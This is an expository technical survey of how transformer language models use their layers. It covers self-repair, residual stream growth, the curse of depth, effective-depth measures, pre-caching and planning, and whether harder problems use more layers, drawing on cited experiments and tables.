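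If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, including Pythia 1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

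Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component. This normalisation divides the stream by its length, and removing a head's write often shortens the stream. If the divisor falls by about 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains perhaps 30% of self-repair.

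Neighbouring layers also interact during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the vectors that adjacent layers write to the residual stream. It averaged around −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens, meaning that each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one wrote. The paper found this cancellation in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It happens mostly in the first two thirds of the network.

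To test whether the second of two layers responds to the first, researchers changed the size of the first layer's write before the second layer read it. A larger write made the second layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the write, the second layer often wrote partly in the missing direction itself, especially early in the network. The researchers warn that such extreme changes put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible.

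This kind of cancellation makes a layer look less important than it is. Suppose layer 10 writes 10 units along some direction and layer 11 removes 4 of them. Without layer 10, layer 11 might write nothing along that direction, or even add 1 unit. Removing layer 10 would then lower the total by only 5 or 6 units, even though the layer wrote 10.

Retraining can also hide a model's dependence on the deleted layers, because the remaining layers can learn to compensate for them. Gromov and colleagues simply deleted the deepest layers of Llama 2 70B, except the last. Without retraining, the model quickly fell towards chance on MMLU. After retraining on a few hundred million tokens of web text, it did about as well as the version with carefully chosen deletions.

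Gromov and colleagues think healing mostly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. That is plausible after so little training, but the remaining layers could also have taken over some of the deleted layers' work. In ShortGPT, Men and colleagues replaced the deleted layers with small MLPs and retrained the model. Its XSum score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9, so this amount of retraining didn't restore everything.

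Average loss over ordinary text can also hide damage to rare, difficult tokens. When Men and colleagues removed one layer from the compressed Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 8.03 to 8.37, an increase of 0.04 nats in the average loss. That increase could come from every token becoming slightly harder to predict, or from about one token in 70 losing 95% of its probability while the rest were unaffected. Those few tokens could be the digits of a sum or the name that answers a question.

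## What do the later layers contribute, to this token and to later ones?

Deleting a layer shows how well a model performs without it, but not what the layer normally does. Csordás, Manning and Potts studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten random problems from GSM8K. They found that layers in the second half matter about as much for the current prediction as those in the first half, but that the later layers depend little on one another and hardly affect the model's computations at later tokens.

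The relative size of the writes drops around the middle of the network, most steeply for attention. Attention is the only sublayer that moves information between tokens, so this drop suggests that the later layers contribute less to later tokens than the earlier layers do.

### What changes when the model skips a late layer

To test how layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time with one layer skipped. For every layer l above the skipped one, they compared its normal write w_l with its write w̄_l in the second run:

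change = ‖w_l − w̄_l‖ / ‖w_l‖.

If layer 50 normally writes (3, 4) but writes (3, 3) when the model skips layer 45, the relative change is 1/5 = 0.2. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that even an occasional dependence would show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half often greatly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed later writes much less, although it affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. These results are compatible if late layers contribute to the output independently of one another. Suppose "mat" is 1 logit ahead of "sofa" halfway through the stack, and four later layers each add 0.5 to its lead. If these are the only two candidates, "mat" gets a probability of 95%. Without one of the four layers it gets 92%, even though the other three write exactly what they would have written with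 that layer in place.

In another version of the test, the researchers skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few at the very top. Second-half layers also affected the predictions at later tokens much less than first-half layers did.

This is partly due to the architecture, because later tokens can read what a layer writes only in the layers above it. But layer 45 still has 35 layers above it, and the effect is already weak there.

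The text was also the same in both runs. In normal use, skipping a late layer can change which token the model emits, and the new token then affects the computation for every later token from the first layer up. Late layers therefore strongly influence the rest of the text through the choice of each token, but they don't seem to influence it through the keys and values they produce.

From about the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the logit lens reading and the final output falls, and the two share more and more of their top five tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude from this that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token, using information already in the stream. They consider this wasteful, since most practical tasks depend only on the top few tokens. But the refinement does lower the training loss, which keeps falling as the correct token becomes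 more probable, even when that token already ranks first.

The researchers also looked for individual layers that read what particular earlier layers had written. They subtracted one layer's write from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. Only a few pairs of layers had strong links between tokens, and some of these pairs were far apart in the stack, as one would expect from mechanisms like induction heads.

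Ten math problems are a narrow basis for a claim about language models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results, and so did a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions, although all its layers mattered somewhat more for later predictions. In Qwen 3, the contrast between the two halves was weaker. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. Most of the exchange between tokens began around layer 40 of 64, where one layer collected much of the information from earlier tokens. The last layers of this model still had little effect on later predictions, but the change didn't happen at the halfway point.

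### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

Deeper models tend to be better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted the score even after controlling for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one has too few layers to perform, or it could spread the same computations over more, smaller steps.

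To find out which, they took two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f that predicts the larger model's stream from the smaller model's stream on the same text. They measured the error relative to the length of the stream:

error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖.

The small model has 28 layers and the large one 48, so there were more than 1,300 maps, one for each pair of layers. The best matches lay along a diagonal, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted the stream halfway up the large one. If the large model's extra layers performed new computations, no layer of the small model should have predicted them well. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model is more or less a stretched version of the smaller one.

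This is suggestive, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. A low error also means only that the map predicts most of the stream. Both models process the same text, so much of what they store should match even if they use it differently. In the J-space experiments with Claude, the part of the stream with the most influence on the answer made up no more than about a tenth of the stream's variance. A new computation in the larger model with a similar share of the variance could leave the diagonal almost unchanged.

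### Why the same write counts for less in a later layer

Late layers have a weak effect partly because the stream has grown by the time they write to it. Suppose a layer writes a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20. The write turns the stream by arctan(10/20), or about 27 degrees. If the stream has length 200, the same write turns it by only about 3 degrees. Later sublayers read a normalised copy of the stream, which keeps its direction but discards its length, so the second write changes their input much less.

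The stream grows even if every layer writes the same amount. After L unrelated writes of length 1, its length is about √L, or about 10 after 100 layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that the next layer would have to write a vector of roughly that length to overwrite what is there.

Training can enlarge the later layers' writes to compensate for the stream's growth. Csordás and colleagues point out that most training runs discourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the writes grow with depth, but more slowly than the stream.

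This also helps explain why the late layers depend so little on one another. When a layer's write is small compared with the stream, removing it barely changes what the next layer reads. The unembedding still receives the full write directly, so the layer can affect the prediction with little effect on the layers after it.

The size of the writes relative to the stream varies from model to model. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured the length of the stream in a range of models. In GPT2-XL it grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of almost five. The writes of both sublayers grew at a similar rate over most of that range, so later layers could still change the stream's direction about as much as earlier ones. Growth of the stream therefore weakens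 late layers only if their writes grow more slowly than the stream does.

Not every model showed this pattern. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the length of the residual stream grew faster than exponentially, and in some of EleutherAI's models it shrank at some layers. The first token of a text often behaved differently from the rest.

Heimersheim and Turner then looked for the cause in the weights. The matrices through which attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the heads' actual output. When the researchers fed normalised random vectors into the MLPs, the output also grew with depth, at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. Both results suggest that the growth comes from the layers' trained weights. The evidence is incomplete, though, because random inputs produced much larger outputs than real inputs did, and no single weight matrix in the MLPs grew at the expected rate.

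They favor the explanation that growth is an easy way to weaken old items. To erase an item exactly, a layer has to write its negative at the right strength, which is difficult when the layer has no access to the stream's norm. Making every new item slightly larger is easier. An item that GPT2-XL wrote at layer 5 and left unchanged would have only about a fifth of its original relative strength by layer 41. The experiments on GELU-4L showed that models can also erase items directly, so growth can't be the only way they make room.

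### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that pre-normalisation is why deeper layers contribute much less than earlier ones, though they still contribute something.

Their argument uses a layer's derivative, which describes how its output responds to a small change in the stream. For a sublayer f it is

∂h_{l+1} / ∂h_l = I + ∂f(Norm(h_l)) / ∂h_l.

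The identity matrix I appears because the stream passes the sublayer unchanged. The other term shrinks as the stream grows, because Norm divides by σ, the typical size of the stream's entries. In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, the variance of the last layer's output rose to as much as 175 during training, which corresponds to a σ of about 13. A change of 0.1 in one entry of that stream reaches the next sublayer as a change of less than 0.01. The derivative therefore approaches I, and the layer hardly responds to what earlier layers have written.

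Sun and colleagues prove that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. In the exponential case, the combined effect of even infinitely many layers on the derivative stays bounded, so the derivatives of the deepest layers must be close to the identity. The proof assumes that the stream and the weights follow independent normal distributions, which holds at best before training. A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can also still be useful. For example, a layer that added the same vector to every stream would have a derivative of exactly the identity and could improve the predictions.

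Better evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where the normalisation sits. In the pre-normalisation model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. The other model uses an older design that normalises after each addition, which stops the stream from growing. Its late layers mattered, while its early layers could be removed with little harm. However, training the older design failed completely in these experiments at 250 million parameters or more.

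Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps pre-normalisation but divides the normalised copy by the square root of the layer's number:

input to layer l = Norm(h_l) / √l.

In layer 64, the sublayers read a copy an eighth of the usual size. It may seem odd to help late layers by weakening their input, which also makes their writes smaller. But the stream then grows much more slowly, and in the 130-million-parameter model the variance at the last layer stayed at about 25. These are the perplexities after training:

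| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard model | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. This 17% reduction in perplexity is a large gain for such a simple change. In the smallest model, removing a late layer did more damage to the scaled version than to the standard one.

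Later tests of LayerNorm Scaling have been less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a 360-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.18 to 2.16 but raised the larger model's from 1.96 to 1.97. With it, the larger model scored almost ten points higher on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks but nearly three points lower on math word problems. Its later layers didn't contribute more, either. Tuned lens readings agreed with the final output at earlier layers than in the standard model, whereas the method should make them agree later. The 1.7-billion model was trained on 45 times as much text as the 1-billion model of Sun and colleagues, so perhaps the method mostly speeds up the early part of training.

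*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, compared several methods at depths of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while the ordinary pre-normalisation model kept improving up to 256 layers and did worse at 512. If the late layers were idle, adding layers should have stopped helping much sooner. They do seem to become less useful, though. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of the same width but different depths and found that individual layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant.

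Kapl and colleagues also found that the training method can change how a model uses its depth. They tested MIDAS, which grows a model during training by repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers, and their own variant, LIDAS. On a variable-tracking task, a normally trained model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. At 1.7 billion parameters, LIDAS matched the standard model's loss of 1.96 and raised its score on math word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%. All these models use pre-normalisation, so the position of the normalisation can't fully determine how much the late layers do. The higher math score also suggests that the standard model could have used its depth better, at least for math.

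### How different can the layers be?

Much of the case that late layers contribute little is based on how similar the residual stream looks before and after them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows that this similarity is mostly a result of adding vectors to a running total.

They compare layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes the streams at two layers for the same 10,000 text passages and checks whether both layers arrange the passages in the same way. The result is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Let ρ(k) be the average CKA of layers that are k steps apart. The effective depth of a model with L layers is then

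D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1.

If every layer held a completely different state, all ρ(k) would be 0 and D would equal L. If all layers held the same state, D would be 1.

If we ignore the embedding and assume that all layers' writes are equal in size and unrelated to each other, the stream after layer i is the sum of i writes. The stream after a later layer j contains the same i writes and j − i others, and the CKA of the two streams is i/j. Layers 16 and 32 therefore have a similarity of 0.5, and layers 31 and 32 have a similarity of 0.97, although no layer has repeated anything.

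Putting these values into the formula turns the sum over k into 1/L times the sum of i/j over all pairs with i < j. For a fixed j, the terms add up to (1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j = (j − 1)/2. Adding this up over all j gives L(L − 1)/4, so the denominator is

1 + (2/L) × L(L − 1)/4 = (L + 1)/2,

and D = 2L/(L + 1).

With 32 layers this is 64/33, or about 1.94, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers. Every layer may therefore write something different in a model with an effective depth of 1.9, so it would be a mistake to divide 1.9 by 32 and conclude that the model uses only 6% of its depth.

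Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 models and compared them with this reference value. These are five of them:

| Model | Layers | Reference value | Effective depth | Gap below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.97 | 1.34 | 32% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 32 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 1.96 | 2.30 | −18% |

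Fifteen of the 16 models were below the reference, by 21 to 44%. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, seemingly because of its first token, whose stream is up to 11 times as long as the others. When the researchers left this token out or gave every token's stream the same length, Gemma fell below the reference too.

More realistic references help explain the gap between the idealised reference and the actual value. Allowing for unequal writes and for the embedding didn't close the gap in any model. Allowing for the measured similarity between different layers' writes more than closed it, putting the reference below the actual value in all 16 models. So correlation between the writes is the main reason the states are more alike than they would be with unrelated writes.

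Correlated writes can still be useful. CKA doesn't distinguish a vector from its negative, so a layer that cancels part of the previous layer's write counts as similar to it, just like a layer that repeats the write. Patrawala and colleagues found a good deal of such cancellation between neighbouring layers, and it can be a useful correction. Models with random weights also have about the same effective depth as trained ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, effective depth was lower before training, at about 1.1, so training made its layers more distinct.

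This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that layers are wasted because angular distances are low or because Block Influence measures only small changes in direction. It doesn't answer the skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, which measure how layers respond when a write is removed rather than how similar the states are.

### Do spare layers prepare for later tokens?

If the next token is easy to predict, a model could use its remaining layers to compute information that helps predict later ones. Attention makes this possible, since later tokens can read keys and values from every layer. A layer with no effect on the current prediction could therefore still contribute to later predictions.

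Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways the residual stream at one token can come to contain information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the current prediction, because training has rewarded its later use. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, which happens to be useful later too. For example, in "the cat sat on the", the information that the subject is an animal helps to predict "mat", and it may also help two sentences later.

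In normal training, the prediction error at token 50 also adjusts the computations at tokens 1 to 49, because the computation at token 50 uses their results. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that each computation was trained only to improve the prediction at its own token. Later tokens could still use the earlier results. They call this myopic training, and the resulting increase in loss, the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

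The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a lot. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers. Usually the correct output is the current number, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. It is hard for such a small model to compute ten sines at once, but easy to compute one as each number arrives.

The normally trained model computed the sines in advance. A linear probe could read sin(10x_n) from the stream after the first layer at position n, even though that value was of no use for the current output. This held even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. The normal model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

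Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, so nearly all of that benefit came from breadcrumbs. Another model read the normal model's stored results for earlier tokens and was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26 nats, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the normal model's next-token loss by only about 0.02 nats.

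Pre-caching became more important with size in the Pythia family, up to the largest model tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger. The experiment started from normally trained weights and used only short passages, so it may underestimate how much preparation helps on long texts. The amount of preparation also depends on the kind of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and found that their computations on a prompt contained information mostly about the next few tokens when the text followed a simple grammar, but a good deal about tokens further ahead when the task was to find a path.

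The best-known example of planning in a large model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidates for the second line's rhyme, such as "rabbit", were already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the second line with another rhyme, and inserting a different word could make it write a line that led up to that word. This looks like pre-caching, since the first word of the second line hardly depends on the rhyme. But the rhyme may already help a little with choosing how the line begins, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

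Planning of this kind is compatible with the weak effect of late layers on later tokens if it happens early enough in the stack. Suppose an 80-layer model finds "rabbit" at layer 30 while it processes the line break. At each word of the second line, layers 31 to 80 can then read the plan and steer towards it. If the model found "rabbit" only at layer 75, just five layers could read it, and most of the computation for the next word would already be done. Training should therefore push preparation into the early and middle layers, where Csordás and colleagues found the strongest effects on later tokens.

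This makes it unlikely that a model uses spare layers to prepare for later tokens. If it settles an easy token halfway through its layers, the ones left over are the late layers, which are the least able to help later tokens. Early and middle layers can work on the current token and later ones at the same time, whether the current token is easy or hard. The skipping experiments can't separate the two kinds of work, because removing a layer removes both what the model computed in advance and the breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also help later ones.

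## Do harder problems use more layers?

The adaptive-depth claim is that a model uses more of its layers on harder inputs. Researchers who average over whole answers find little sign of this, but those who look at single tokens do find differences. For example, a noun usually takes more layers to become the top prediction than "the" does, and in some models the answer to a question about a long chain of family relations takes more layers than the answer to one about a short chain.

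There is good reason to expect harder problems to use more layers, because a layer can build on an intermediate result only if an earlier layer has produced it. Csordás and colleagues derive two predictions from this. Problems with more dependent steps should use the later layers more, and within one problem, later steps should happen in later layers.

### Residual erasure

To test the second prediction, they erased one token's residual stream at one layer. They replaced it with the average stream at that layer, taken over many tokens from GSM8K problems, left every other token's stream alone and ran the remaining layers. The effect of the erasure is the largest change in the output probabilities at any token of the answer:

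effect(t, l) = max ‖y − ȳ‖,

where y is the normal output and ȳ the output after erasing token t at layer l. An average stream contains nothing specific to the token. If erasing a token at layer 50 changes nothing, the layers above no longer need anything from that token's stream.

If a model works through "5 + 7 − 4 + 9 =" from left to right, it needs the 5 and the 7 first and the 9 last, so erasing the 9 should do damage up to a higher layer than erasing the 5. Csordás and colleagues found no such order in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. On a basic arithmetic prompt, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network and very little after it. The pattern was less clear for a question that combined two facts, but the second half of the network again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but early and late steps still used the same layers.

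Residual erasure shows when the model stops reading a token, which may be before it combines that token with others. A model could copy all four numbers to the last position by the middle of the network, then add them there one at a time in the later layers. That seems unlikely in Llama, because the skipping experiments showed that its later layers depend little on one another. But the erasure test covers only individual prompts, so it can't rule this out for arithmetic in general.

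### The depth score

For the first prediction, they needed one number per problem that they could compare across levels of difficulty. They reused the skipping test for effects on later tokens, with the cut-off placed inside the answer. If e_l is the average change that skipping layer l causes in the writes of the layers above, the depth score is

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l.

The score is the average layer number, with each layer l weighted by its effect, e_l. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. In a second version, e_l is the change in the output probabilities at later tokens.

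Csordás and colleagues computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of hops from one fact to the next. A two-hop question might be "What is the capital of the country where sushi comes from?" They used 20 random examples for each level. In Llama 3.1 70B and 8B and in three Qwen 3 models, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. They were surprised to find no evidence of dynamic computation, and say they can't explain how the models solve harder problems without it.

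However, the score can miss differences in how many layers a problem uses, because it measures only their average depth, weighted by how much each layer is used. If an easy problem uses layers 2 and 3 of four equally and a hard one uses all four equally, both score 2.5. Csordás and colleagues partly address this, because they also plotted each layer's effect separately and saw no increase in the importance of the deeper layers for harder problems.

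The score also measures only effects on later tokens. A late layer that determines the current token but doesn't affect later ones gets almost no weight, even though such layers are where we would expect a difference if the adaptive-depth claim were true. Twenty examples per level are enough to detect a large shift, but a shift of two or three layers could easily go undetected.

### Three benchmarks, three measures

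Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) made a larger comparison in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. They tested 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (everyday situations), GSM8K (school math) and AIME24 (a 2024 math contest for high school students). For each size, they compared a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

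They define effective depth in three ways:

- by cosine, as the layer where the average cosine between the writes and the stream turns from negative to positive, so that layers stop erasing and start reinforcing
- by KL divergence, as the layer where the difference between the logit lens reading and the final output drops below half its maximum
- by overlap, as the first layer where the reading and the output share more than 30% of their top five tokens

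These are some of their results, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Layers | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, base | 64 | Cosine | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 32B, base | 64 | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B, base | 64 | Overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| 32B, R1-trained | 64 | Cosine | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| 32B, R1-trained | 64 | KL divergence | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| 1.5B, base | 28 | KL divergence | 20 | 22 | 23 |
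| 1.5B, R1-trained | 28 | KL divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth hardly depends on the task and that models don't use more layers for harder problems. Reasoning training didn't increase effective depth either. Measured by KL divergence, the R1-trained 32B model's effective depth was two layers lower than the base model's on every benchmark. They attribute these models' better reasoning to longer written solutions rather than deeper computation per token.

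A model's effective depth depends on how it is measured. The 32B base model reaches its effective depth after about 70% of its layers by the cosine measure and after more than 90% by either of the other two. These results are compatible because a model can begin to reinforce what is in its stream long before the logit lens reading resembles the output. Gahtan and colleagues' measure, which is based on the similarity of states, gave an effective depth of at most 2.3 for every model they tested. That measure averages the stream over a whole passage, so it can't compare easy and hard tokens.

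The table also contains an obvious outlier. Measured by KL divergence, the R1-trained 1.5B model has an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24. Presumably the divergence fell below half its maximum near the start and then rose again, and effective depth is defined by the first drop. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "exhibit some instability", particularly the two based on the logit lens.

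Effective depth differed slightly between the benchmarks. Measured by cosine, it was one to four layers higher on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, and the same in the other five. This is weak support at best for the adaptive-depth claim. The difference may have more to do with mathematics as a subject than with difficulty, because all four instruction-trained models had a higher effective depth on school math than on AIME24. Measured by KL divergence, effective depth was higher on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in the 1.5B and 14B models, equal in the 7B models and lower in the 32B models.

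*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searches for a good path through a trained model's layers for each input. The path can skip some layers and repeat others. On harder sets of problems, the chosen paths spread more evenly over the layers, especially in a model with 8 billion parameters. In a 3-billion model, the paths mostly used the early and late layers rather than the middle ones. This suggests that middle layers are harder to do without on difficult problems, but it doesn't show that they contribute more on those problems in the unaltered model, which runs every layer once.

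### Family stories

Curth and colleagues suspected that the earlier tests were too loosely controlled, because a contest problem differs from a completion task in subject, vocabulary and length as well as difficulty. They used a program that generates short family stories, in which difficulty depends on how many relations, or hops, the model has to combine. In one two-hop story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that she is Michael's daughter. The stories have 2 to 10 hops and no irrelevant details, and the answer is always a single token, so the model has to produce it in one forward pass.

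They applied the logit lens to the last token of each story, using 100 stories for each number of hops, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the readings began to show family relations with high probability at around two thirds of the depth. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the accuracy of the readings began to rise several layers earlier for stories with few hops than for stories with many.

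This is the most direct evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary pretrained models, but the models often got the long stories wrong, which weakens it. Suppose accuracy starts to improve at layer 20 for all stories, but climbs to 90% on short ones and only 20% on long ones. The curve for long stories would take more layers to become visibly different from zero, so it would seem to start later. Comparing only stories that the model answers correctly would remove this problem, although the remaining long stories might be the easier ones.

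The final answers can also be misleading. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories in its intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect the cause was the missing chat format, which they left out to keep the answer to one token.

Activation patching, with one relation in each story changed, gave a different kind of result. In longer stories, restoring the original stream at the changed word stopped recovering the original answer at an earlier layer, which means that later tokens had received the information sooner. When the stories involved only siblings, restoring the stream at the last token also began to recover the answer earlier in longer stories. With more varied relations, only the effect at the changed word remained.

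In the varied stories, a longer chain seems to widen the range of layers that move information between tokens, mostly because this movement starts earlier. In the sibling stories, both ends of the range moved, so the movement may simply have shifted to earlier layers. Neither pattern fits a model that needs extra later layers for hard problems. A longer story also has more tokens that could receive information about a relation, so length alone may explain some of the early movement. The patching results use at most 30 stories per setting.

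### What finetuning changes

Pretrained models have to predict all kinds of text, and few were trained on puzzles like these. Curth and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, using both full finetuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which here added small trainable corrections only to the attention sublayers.

Both the fully finetuned models and the LoRA models learned the task. With full finetuning, the answers to harder stories appeared at later layers in the logit lens, especially in the larger models. With LoRA, they appeared at about the same depth for every number of hops. Patching showed that both kinds of model started mixing information between tokens at earlier layers for longer chains and finished at later ones. The fully finetuned models used many more layers for this overall.

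But full finetuning destroyed the models' general ability. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 14.2 on Wikipedia text before finetuning, 14.5 after LoRA and more than 1,000 after full finetuning. The fully finetuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any they had trained on, while the LoRA models did as well as before. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to use all its layers for ten hops has none left for an eleventh. They also think that the need to handle ordinary text limits adaptation in normal models, because the early layers are occupied with combining tokens into words.

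Csordás and colleagues had also finetuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Its later layers seemed to have become more important, but residual erasure showed that this affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. The model still stopped using the numbers at the same depth as before. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was a tenth of the one Curth and colleagues used. Perhaps a model adapts its depth only if training changes it enough to damage its other abilities, though the two experiments also differ in task and model size.

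Training from scratch had a clearer effect. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic alone, and in all of them the later steps of a problem used deeper layers. The models used more of their layers for the answers when they didn't also have to learn to predict the questions. The numbers in a question such as "What is 48 times 7?" can't be guessed, so a model trained to predict them has to use some of its layers to spread probability over many possible numbers. Although these results come from inspecting four examples by hand, they show that the depth a transformer uses can vary with the problem, and that what the model has to predict during training influences whether it does.

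### Easy words and hard words

The clearest differences appear between one token and the next. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranks first. These are rough averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Predicted token | Layer where it first ranks first |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
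| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 |
| Three-token answer, first token | 27 |
| Three-token answer, second token | 20 |
| Three-token answer, third token | 12 |

In Llama3-8B, the values for determiners were similar to those for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the model stopped at layer 10, its top token would match the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for other words.

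The difference between word classes partly reflects frequency, because the early guesses are mostly very common words. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they looked at the layer where a prediction last moved into first place, but a lucky early guess may have stayed in first place through the remaining layers. Comparing predictable and unpredictable uses of the same word would better separate frequency from difficulty.

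Facts whose answers have several tokens come closer to such a test. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to find the place before it can write "New", the first token of the answer. Once "New York" is in the text, the third token, "City", follows almost automatically. The fall from layer 27 to layer 12 is therefore good evidence that depth varies with how much is left to work out. The averages include only cases where the model was right, so wrong answers can't have produced the difference. However, the first token was averaged over 409 prompts and the third over 924, so the comparison isn't entirely between tokens of the same answers.

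The first token of a multi-token answer also appears at a much later layer than a single-token answer does. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of the answer before producing the first token. Frequency could also explain the difference. Tokenizers give common names their own token and split rare ones, so a name such as "France" may be easier to recall because it is more common.

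Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found similar differences in the written reasoning of newer models. They compared the logit lens distribution p_l at each layer with the final distribution p_L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D_l = H((p_L + p_l)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_l),

where H is the entropy. D_l is zero when the distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D_l is at most 0.5, and counts as a "deep-thinking" token if that happens in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. Tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late, and so did the answer, "13". When the model wrote "13" again, the token settled in earlier layers than the first time.

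That last detail is only one example, but it is useful because the token and its general frequency are the same each time, while the model can now copy the answer from the text instead of working it out.

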